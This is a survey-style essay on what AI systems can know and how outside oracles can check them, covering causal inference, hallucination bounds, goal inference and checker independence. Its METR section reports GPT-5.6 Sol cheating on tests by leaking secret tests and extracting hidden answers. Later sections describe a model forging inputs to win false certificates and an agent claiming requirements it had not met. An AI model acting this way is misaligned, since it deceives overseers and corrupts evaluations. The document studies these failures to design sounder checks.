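The hospital's assistant has learned from reports of clinical trials as well as patient records, so it may know what the drug does without having to infer it. Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem, because text can state the causal assumptions that the theorem requires. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person. A model can't learn why from those figures alone, but it can from a sentence explaining that wealth leads to both more research and more chocolate. Willig and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 21 of 36 questions about everyday physics correctly, and that its answers about causes could change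 with the wording of the question. Today's models are far better, which strengthens their argument.

In the later paper *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue that language models merely recite such facts. One can learn that air gets colder with altitude by measuring temperatures in many places and working out the relationship, or by reading an encyclopedia. They call only the first "understanding". They also point out that a model trained on text will pick up false claims along with true ones.

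It matters little to the hospital whether reciting a fact counts as understanding it. Most doctors have not run trials of the drugs they prescribe either, and a recited fact can be correct. A trial report in the training text can therefore rule out model B as well as a new trial would, provided that the report is accurate and applies to this hospital. The report is still an outside reference, but it reached the system before the managers asked their question.

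It is harder to tell whether the trial's result applies to this hospital. Suppose half of the patients in the trial had a mild illness. The drug raised the share of short stays by 60 percentage points among them and had no effect on the rest, so the average effect was 30 points. If only 20% of this hospital's patients have a mild illness, the average effect here should be 12 points. That calculation depends on two facts that aren't in the report. The first is the share of mild cases at this hospital, which the assistant may find in the records. The second is that the drug helps mild cases here as much as it did in the trial. It might not, because the hospital might use a different dose or already discharge mild cases so early that the drug would make little difference. The assistant needs evidence from the hospital to check this, even if it has the trial's result.

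Models can also be wrong about facts of the first kind. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested models on statistics about the United States population, using ten public sources on subjects such as health, income and crime. In one format, they asked a model many times whether a person of a certain age had ever used marijuana, and compared how often it answered "yes" with the rate in a national survey. The models did poorly overall, which matters when, in the paper's example, a 45-year-old woman with persistent fatigue asks how likely someone like her is to have diabetes.

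Plečko and colleagues conclude from the hierarchy theorem that the models' knowledge of interventions must also be limited. They are right that this knowledge must be incomplete, since anyone who knew the result of every intervention, including doing nothing, would also know what happens when nobody intervenes. But a model can still know the result of a particular intervention, for example from a trial report that a drug lowers blood pressure, without knowing how common high blood pressure is. The test also covers only what models remember, whereas an assistant with access to the hospital's database can look up its figures.

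### Training on the results of experiments

If observations can't teach a model what causes what, an obvious remedy is to train it on experiments. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tried this with a small language model trained from scratch on artificial worlds. In the test worlds, X raised Y, but a hidden factor made them appear to move in opposite directions. A model that copied the observed pattern would get the direction of the effect wrong.

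Xun first varied the share of experimental data in training from 0 to 100%, while giving the model only observations at test time. More experimental data did not make the model better at finding the direction, which is not very surprising because those observations suggested the wrong one. In a more informative comparison, Xun trained models only on questions about interventions, varied the evidence that came with each question, and tested them on 50 worlds. "No clear effect" means the model predicted almost no change in Y.

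| Evidence with each question | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four errors in the last row are about as many as chance variation in the evidence would produce. In the middle row, the model had relevant experimental results but still often followed the observations. When Xun deleted the observations and changed nothing else, the same trained model found the right direction in 7 of the 9 worlds tested. It had learned how to use experimental results, but the misleading observations often kept it from doing so.

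This is a single-author study of small models in invented worlds, and Xun's larger model, with almost a billion parameters, mostly predicted no clear effect even when it saw only experiments. Large commercial models may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that a system can have the evidence to settle a causal question and still answer from the records. Better training might help in such a case, since the system already has the information it needs. If an assistant has both a trial report and ten years of patient records, it would be sensible to ask it for an answer based on the trial alone and see whether the answer changes.

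### Coded rules as an oracle

*CoEvo* trains a model against a set of coded rules, and a rule engine, rather than the model, decides what is correct. Its tasks involve chains of causes. In a building's ventilation system, for example, a stuck valve makes a coil cold, and the cold coil makes the supplied air too cold. The model writes several chains for each problem, and the engine checks every step. When two chains contradict each other, the model proposes a test that would separate them, and the engine runs it on the details of the case. The model also invents new problems, which the engine must certify before they are used in training.

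The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on industrial faults, medical diagnoses and legal cases. The legal "causes" are conditions in statutes, so only the first two subjects are causal in the ordinary sense. The table gives average scores as percentages. A chain counts as right only if its conclusion is correct, every step the rules cover passes, and the steps are enough to establish the conclusion.

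| Model | Right conclusion | Right chain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.6 | 26.3 |
| Rewarded for conclusions only | 73.1 | 32.2 |
| CoEvo | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without special training | 87.3 | 71.4 |

Rewarding only the conclusion nearly doubled the share of correct conclusions but barely improved the chains leading to them, so the model was often right for the wrong reasons. Those wrong reasons are causal errors even when the diagnosis is correct, because a technician who acts on a wrong intermediate step may replace a working part.

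When the researchers replaced the rule engine with votes among the model's own attempts, the share of correct chains on industrial faults fell from 92.7% to 78.8%. Disagreement among the attempts was still useful for finding errors. The engine marked more than 40% of the steps on which they disagreed as wrong, compared with 7% to 11% of similar steps on which they agreed. A vote would miss the errors in the steps on which they agreed.

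CoEvo's advantage over Claude is less impressive than it looks, because CoEvo was trained with rules drawn from the same knowledge as the test cases. But the advantage is probably more than familiarity with those rules. When the researchers rescored the medical answers with rules compiled from an independent medical database, CoEvo's score changed by only 1.1 points.

Specialists spent 130 hours writing the 334 rules for the three subjects. The researchers don't claim that passing answers are valid in real clinics or courts. If a hospital specialist had concluded from the records that the drug shortens stays and written that down as a rule, the engine would pass every chain that used the rule, under model B as well as under model A.

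## Objective correctness: whether claims fit the facts and actions fit the goal

Some claims, such as a person's date of birth, need neither interpretation nor an experiment. A system that doesn't have the date can't work it out by reasoning. A language model may state a date anyway, and researchers call such a plausible falsehood a *hallucination*.

### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern and so can't be inferred from one another. It proves that a calibrated base model makes false claims about such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text, even if everything in that text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know".

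Roughly, a model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text. This does not depend on the confidence stated in its output.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. The *singleton rate* is then 20%. About 20% of new statements from the same sources will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated base model imitates those sources, so about 20% of the birthdays it generates will also be for such people. It will almost always give a date anyway, because in real text "She was born on" is almost always followed by one. A guessed date is right once in 365 times, so the model's error rate is about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

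The errors therefore come mainly from facts the model never saw. The facts it saw once only indicate how many of those there are.

Kalai and colleagues' exact bound allows for chance and for imperfect calibration. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here, s is the singleton rate, E is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For the 100 million statements, the bound is 18.0% minus δ. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, it falls to 7.7% minus δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave its more probable answers too much or too little probability overall, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions.

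The bound does not apply to facts that follow a rule, such as sums, or to facts repeated in the training text, such as the capitals of countries. Kalai and Vempala add that titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so invented references must have another cause. More training text may not remove the problem for rarer facts, because in many datasets the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the dataset grows.

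### What abstaining achieves

An internal check can be very accurate even when the model doesn't know the fact in question. If a model has never seen a person's birthday, any date it proposes has a 1/365 chance of being right, so a check that rejects every date is wrong only once in 365 times. Abstaining keeps the model from stating a false birthday, but someone who needs the birthday still doesn't have it.

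Kalai and colleagues use abstention to show that hallucination is not inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of answers could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would not be a calibrated imitation of human text.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that released models still guess largely because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t at 75%, an error loses three points. A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better by abstaining, which still scores zero.

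Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. When the grading deducted three or nine points for an error, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Each model then answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This internal check reduced errors in every model. It also reduced the number of right answers, so it lowered scores under ordinary grading but raised them under grading with a stated penalty for errors.

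The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, which may not be clear from the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

### Facts that changed after training

Kalai and Vempala assume that the world doesn't change, and they list outdated training text as a separate cause of error. Unlike the birthday problem, outdated text also affects facts that the model has seen thousands of times.

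Suppose one in five hospitals replaces its director each year, and a model finished training a year ago. About 80% of the directors' names it learned will still be right. Its weights are the same whether or not a particular director has left, so recalling the name again provides no new evidence. Given today's date, the model can estimate that any one name has an 80% chance of being current, but it can't identify which names are out of date.

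A web search can supply the missing information if it finds a current page. Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not fully solve the problem, because the usual grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive.

### Stronger claims of impossibility

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model cannot avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, even an uncalibrated model that makes statements outside its training text will, with high probability, make some false ones. More training text does not remove the effect as long as the model still goes beyond that text.

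The proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. These assumptions suit birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can tell a true new sum from a false one. The framework also defines a fact as anything the source of the training text might contain. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, and a mistake in Wikipedia would count as a fact.

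Das and Srivastava also note that many different sources could have produced the same training text. The text alone therefore isn't enough to determine how often a model hallucinates, just as the assistant's state wasn't enough to determine which hospital it was in.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes a bolder claim. He treats a model as a collection of components that each hold some knowledge and compete to influence the answer. In his main theorem, no way of combining their contributions can always have four properties at once:

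- The components report their knowledge truthfully.
- The answer is no more confident than their contributions justify.
- Every component with relevant knowledge takes part.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

The theorem assumes that the components hold independent private knowledge, and it applies only when they compete to assert a fact they all hold. Karpowicz also proves versions for components that report probabilities and for the transformer, the design behind most language models. In the transformer version, the amount of excess confidence depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts, so it can change while the answer stays the same.

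Karpowicz acknowledges that none of this proves that an answer must be false, since an overconfident answer can be right. He leaves tests on real models to future work. In one of his examples, a model knows that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but not how the talks ended. The model could say so, but Karpowicz objects that users may find that answer less satisfying than an invented outcome. Developers might tolerate hallucination for that reason, but it doesn't prove that they must. The title therefore overstates what the theorems prove. For factual errors, the bound from facts seen once is more informative, because it predicts a rate for a specific kind of fact.

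### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

A recommendation can rest entirely on true statements and still defeat its purpose. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might recommend shorter stays that lead to more readmissions. To detect this, the assistant would need to know the managers' goal, which it could try to infer from their past decisions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They describe a person by two things:

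- a *reward function* R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation and so represents the person's goal;
- a *planner* p, which turns a goal into behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a goal R fit a person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal, because one possible planner produces π whatever the goal is.

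Suppose the managers always discharge patients early when they have the choice. At least two pairs fit:

| Goal | Value of early discharge | Value of late discharge | Planner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stays | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest value | Early |
| Long stays | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest value | Early |

In the second row, the managers want long stays but always choose the actions that shorten them most. This works for any goal, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged.

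Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more realistic example. Alice has a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and believe he probably doesn't hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confident play that he does. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

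More observation would not remove the ambiguity, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If speaking counts as an action, that knowledge includes everything the person would say when asked about the goal. The person's answers help only if the observer assumes people usually mean what they say.

Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't reveal their goal either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a goal and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to the program, so pairs with opposite goals are about equally simple. Another simple pair describes someone who has no goal and just behaves as observed. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without a proof, that a realistic description would be longer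 because it would have to specify every bias and its strength.

### What observers assume about people

People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation. They hope a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

A common assumption in this research is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often. In one version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^v, where v is its value. With the values in the table, managers who want short stays would choose early discharge 73% of the time, and managers who want long stays would choose it 27% of the time. Each early discharge therefore multiplies the odds that the managers want short stays by e, or about 2.7, and each late one divides them by e.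 After nine early discharges and one late one, the odds have risen by a factor of e⁸, or almost 3,000.

The method can fail when mistakes are systematic. If the managers want patients to recover but consistently overlook readmissions, an observer who expects only random mistakes will conclude that the managers care about short stays, and more data will make the observer more certain. Similarly, a system that shows people manipulative advertisements might infer from their purchases that they like the products.

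Human judgements about rationality also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of the usual assumptions and many descriptions of what people want. The theorem concerns behaviour alone, so it doesn't prevent such a model from guessing goals well. But the assumptions came from people and may not fit the managers of this hospital.

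### Three scores for the same runs

An automatic test that passes or fails each output does not always remove the need to guess the goal, as METR's evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, showed (METR, 2026).

METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* cautions that the time horizon is not how long the model can run without stopping. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

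GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how one scores those runs:

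| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the cheating runs are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The rule for scoring cheating therefore determines whether the model's 50% time horizon is below, at or above the length of these tasks.

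METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR detects cheating. METR therefore relied partly on other test results supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to judge that the model's software abilities were not far beyond those of its best rivals.

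The run records can show that the model read a hidden file, but how to score the run depends on the purpose of the measurement. METR's standard rule makes sense for estimating how well a model does software work within the rules. A security team that wants to know whether the model can get at protected files might count the same run as a success. Discarding the run favours the model if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly.

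The model may have been able to detect some of this cheating itself. It has the information it needs to recognise a violation if the instructions prohibit a strategy, but it has to infer what the testers would accept if the instructions don't mention the strategy. METR believes the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

### Who decides what the goal is

METR could choose a scoring rule because it ran the test. In other cases, several people or organisations may have a claim to decide what counts as success, and each has weaknesses as an oracle.

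The person who made the request usually knows its purpose best and can answer questions about it. But the request may affect people the requester has no right to decide for. Those people know what an outcome would mean for them, but there may be too many to consult, and they may disagree. Institutions such as regulators, courts and ethics committees can set rules in advance that apply to everyone, but those rules may not cover the case, and institutions have interests of their own.

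Suppose a plan to discharge 1,000 patients one day earlier raises readmissions from 8% to 12%. If the 40 additional readmissions last six days each, they use up 240 of the 1,000 bed-days saved, which leaves a saving of 760. The managers, who need beds, may consider the plan a success, while the patients may think the saving doesn't justify 40 more readmissions. More data might not bring them any closer, because they can agree on every figure and still judge the plan by different goals.

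A rule about who has the final say can produce a single verdict. For example, the managers may be free to decide as long as readmissions stay below the regulator's limit of 10%. If the plan would not keep readmissions below that limit, it fails even if the managers prefer it. The assistant can also check the plan against this rule, provided that somebody tells it the limit.

Without such a rule, the assistant could try to settle the dispute itself, perhaps by counting votes or weighing bed-days against readmissions. But the outcome may depend on which method it chooses. One vote per person would favour the patients, who outnumber the managers, while placing a high enough value on free beds would favour the managers.

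A model can easily choose a method or a threshold, so Karpowicz is wrong, taken literally, to include which failures we can live with among the "choices no model can make for us". But the people affected have no obligation to accept the model's choice. Their agreement to let an AI system decide would give its decision authority. Without that agreement, the assistant can report that the plan saves 760 bed-days and causes 40 more readmissions, and ask who is entitled to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

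## What an external oracle has to supply

If the hospital's managers get a second opinion about the drug from an outside firm that runs another copy of the assistant's model on the same records, the firm's approval adds very little. To judge whether an oracle is worth consulting, the managers need to know what information it has that the assistant lacks, whether it makes the same mistakes, which cases it covers, what property it tests, whether it can decline to answer, and whether the assistant can influence its verdict.

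### Information the system lacks

An oracle can help only if its reply differs between the two worlds of the central argument. The managers' answer about what they meant by "stay" differs between them, but the pharmacy log is the same in both.

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks step by step, reviewed its own plan and then claimed to have met all six requirements for approving a new supplier. It lacked the required evidence for one of them. A workflow that accepted the agent's claims closed the case, while a program that demanded evidence for each requirement kept the unsupported one open. Salas wrote the paper's small tests for the purpose, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

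### Testing without a reference

Software testers call the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones the *oracle problem*. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications about it, from 1978 to 2012, into four groups:

- 317 use a formal specification of what the program should do.
- 245 derive an oracle from something else, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program.
- 76 look for obvious faults, such as crashes, which are wrong whatever the program is for.
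- 56 have no automatic oracle and try to reduce the work for the human who has to judge.

*Metamorphic testing* belongs to the second group. It checks a known relation between several outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know what any single output should be. For example, sin x must equal sin(π − x) for every angle x in radians. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still run the program on 1 and on π − 1 (about 2.14) and compare the results. If the program treats its inputs as degrees, it will return 0.017 and 0.037, and the test will expose the error.

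A program that returns 2 sin x passes this test, and so does one that always returns zero. A second relation, sin 3x = 3 sin x − 4 sin³x, rules out the first program, and a single known value, sin(π/2) = 1, rules out the second. But a program that computes sin 5x by mistake passes all three tests at every x. Relations between outputs can exclude many wrong programs with little effort, but several may remain, just as both true and false answers satisfied the consistency conditions.

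The hospital's assistant could run similar tests on its query. Shuffling the patients or entering each one twice should not change the average stay. But a query that wrongly counts each stay from surgery would pass both tests.

### Errors the oracle does not share

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote decides each output. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

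*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. The programmers worked at two universities without communicating, so keeping them apart was not enough to make their errors independent.

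One explanation is that some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem writes this as a formula. For a task X, let b(X) be the probability that the producer makes an error, and t(X) the probability that the checker misses it. If the two are independent on each particular task, the share of outputs that are wrong and still pass is

E[b(X)] · E[t(X)] + Cov(b(X), t(X)).

The first term is the product of the two average rates. The second, the covariance, is positive if the producer and the checker tend to have trouble with the same tasks. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and neither makes mistakes on them. On the other half, the producer errs 40% of the time and the checker misses 40% of errors. Then half of 40% × 40%, or 8%, of all outputs are wrong and approved, even though neither copied from the other. That is twice the 4% we would get by multiplying the two average rates, which are both 20%.

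Ghanem calls the ratio of the two figures, here 2, the *coincident-failure ratio*. Evaluators can estimate it by comparing how often a checker misses the producer's own errors with how often it misses errors that somebody else planted. The ratio can also be below 1. If the checker were weak only on the easy tasks, it would miss none of the producer's errors. A checker that works by a different method is therefore a sensible choice, even if its average accuracy is no higher.

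Independence in this sense holds between a particular checker and a particular producer, so a checker may be independent of one producer and share most of its errors with another. An IEEE standard for software verification specifies technical, managerial and financial independence, but as Ghanem points out, two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

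Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI systems to write the programs. They kept the original specification, for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. They then ran those 48 on a million random inputs, and 21 failed on at least one.

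If the versions failed independently, their individual failure rates would determine how often two or more failed on the same input. If P₀ is the probability that no version fails on an input and P₁ the probability that exactly one does, the expected number of joint failures in a million inputs is 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁), or about 115. Two or more versions actually failed together on 429 inputs.

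Most of the joint failures had the same cause. The program had to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

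Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a vote among three. However, one version failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged only about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that one version. A vote protects well against a fault that only one version has, but when two of the three share the circle error, they outvote the correct version.

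*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar pattern with twelve models on 224 problems. Programs from different models failed in more varied ways than programs from one model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### How much language models' errors overlap

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also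 describe a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that used a different measure and likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Two models that err independently will agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of those who err, and the other two attract 15% each. Two unrelated people who both err will then choose the same option 53.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% if they chose at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is, and compares each pair's agreement with the rate those estimates predict. Mistakes in the answer key could also make good models seem to err together.

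These corrections matter for choosing a remedy, because switching to another company's model won't help if every model is prone to the same wrong answer. But the corrections don't make a shared error less harmful, because the wrong answer still passes the check. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers to grade the others. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The weaker models scored too high because their answers were marked right when they repeated the grader's mistakes.

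More recent figures are at least as high. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models each had a 75% chance of being right and erred independently, their majority would be right 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the study concludes that the models collectively know the answers. That is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

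*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + 2r)/3. The typical error therefore falls by only 8% when r is 0.77, compared with 32% when r is 0.2, which is within the range the study cites for human forecasters. The comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

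### Which cases the oracle covers

An oracle that judges only the answers it is given can't detect a missing one. In the equation with solutions 0 and 2, substitution confirmed the 2 but could not reveal the missing 0. Yin makes this distinction central to a proposed scale for verifiers. He asks who set the standard, whether a pass means only that the proposed answers are right or also that none is missing, and over what range of cases this holds.

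| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model itself | Nothing | A statement that it checked its answer |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or code | The output matches the rules | A format check |
| L2 | An independent source of truth | The proposed answers are right | Substitution into an equation |
| L3 | A property that a program can decide | Nothing is missing, for that property | Comparison with the full set of solutions |
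| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing in that domain | A compiler's proof of memory safety |
| L5 | Any source | Nothing is missing, for any property | Impossible |

More testing does not turn L2 into L3. In one of Yin's experiments, three wrong answers passed because none of the tested points were ones where they failed. Testing more points would have made such errors rarer but would not have ruled them out. To rule them out, the verifier has to solve a different problem, such as finding every solution and comparing the whole set with the proposed one.

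Yin argues that questions about the open world can't rise above L2. A trial may confirm that the drug shortens stays, but it can't rule out an undiscovered side effect or a better treatment.

The scale comes from a single-author preprint and needs more testing. Language models that applied it agreed fairly well with one another but only moderately with Yin, and no independent human raters have tried it. A higher level also doesn't mean fewer errors. Yin tested NVIDIA's guard software, in which a model judges messages, and classed its checks as L0. In his test, the check on incoming messages blocked every attack, while the check on outgoing messages blocked none. The scale also puts any other language model's verdict at L0, because models share errors. That makes sense for judging what the verdict guarantees, but it ignores that some pairs of models share far more errors than others.

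### Whether the verdict concerns the right property

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for calculating how likely a model is to give an acceptable response. The method explores possible responses in order of probability and uses an oracle to check each complete one. If responses with a combined probability of 70% pass, 10% fail and 20% remain unexplored, the chance of an acceptable response is between 70% and 90%. This range is strictly guaranteed, but Wadhwa and colleagues stress that the guarantee is relative to the oracle, which in their method reads only the response.

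A guarantee of this kind could establish that 99% of the model's queries will run without an error message, but not that any of them answers the managers' question.

A reference program can also settle what the specification leaves open. In the missile experiment, the specification didn't make clear whether to measure an angle from the inside or the outside. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results under the specification's rule for comparing rounded numbers. The researchers' reference program used the inside angle, so versions that used the outside angle were counted as wrong in some borderline cases. In those cases, the versions disagreed with the reference program but did not necessarily violate the specification.

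### When the oracle should decline

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) studies oracles that return answers outside the range where they are reliable. In the study, models wrote tests for programming contest problems. A common way to find the correct output for a test is to run one program that the contest accepted. But that program may also return an output for a forbidden input, such as an empty list when the problem promises at least one item. If a faulty program returns a different output, the invalid test appears to have caught a fault.

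On 114 problems, a method that generated variations of the tests seemed to raise the share of faulty programs caught by about 12 percentage points. The researchers then ran the selected tests on the other accepted programs and discarded any test on which one of them failed or disagreed, which reduced the gain to about two points for both models tested. The models also could not reliably write the expected outputs themselves. Where all the accepted programs agreed on an output, the two models' outputs matched it only 28% and 50% of the time. These were small models, so newer ones may do better.

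Disagreement among the accepted programs was a good reason to withhold a verdict. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the disputed inputs without knowing how the programs had behaved, and both judged an estimated 94% of them invalid. They judged 3.6% valid, so the procedure also discarded some good tests.

Declining too often is also a problem. Salas wrote a rule that blocked a decision when the file lacked a required type of document. On a set of files prepared separately from the rule, it blocked every file, complete or incomplete, which made it safe but useless.

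An oracle can sometimes work out whether the missing information matters. Yin used invented cases to test the Alvarado score, which helps doctors assess suspected appendicitis from eight findings. In one case, missing findings meant the score could be anything from 3 to 8, which was too wide a range for a firm diagnosis. In another, a blood count was missing, but the score had to be between 7 and 9. Every value in that range indicated high risk, so the oracle could give a verdict without the count.

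### Keeping the system from influencing the verdict

A checker can apply the right rule correctly and still approve the wrong thing if the system supplies what it checks. Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, demonstrated this with physics problems. One asked a model to verify that two objects orbiting each other, with fixed masses of 36 and 29 times the sun's, have a chirp mass of 50. The chirp mass is a quantity that governs the gravitational waves from such a pair:

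M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5).

The chirp mass for these masses is 28.1, so the model should report that the claim is false. But the checker took both the masses and the claimed chirp mass from the model. If the model submits two masses of 57.4 and a chirp mass of 50, the formula holds and the checker approves, even though the question gave different masses. In 15 trials across three problems of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained a false certificate 10 times by changing the masses.

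The remedy was to have the checker read the fixed masses from the problem and calculate the chirp mass itself, so the model could change neither. This checker issued no false certificates in 80 trials, which covered five fields of physics and engineering and two models. Some trials repeated the same problems, so the stronger evidence is that the model has no way to substitute other masses. The system also remained useful. On 50 solvable design problems, the model produced 44 certified designs with the checker, compared with 26 valid designs without it.

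The guarantee covers only the certificates. It did not stop the system from wrongly declaring one solvable problem impossible. A certificate means that a design satisfies the checker's equations, which may omit some of the physics, and someone still has to confirm that the checker has read the problem correctly. In the hospital, by the same principle, the checker would have to take the dates directly from the records and calculate the stays itself, rather than accept a table of dates from the assistant.

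People can be influenced too. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, so the managers could work out the length of stay for a few patients before looking at the assistant's figures. Written approvals also need protection from forgery. Yin cites a security program that blocked every unauthorised action in its tests when the records of users' approvals were genuine, but let 8.8% of attacks succeed when 10% of the records were forged.

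### What each kind of oracle can certify

The table compares eight kinds of oracle, assuming that each works as intended.

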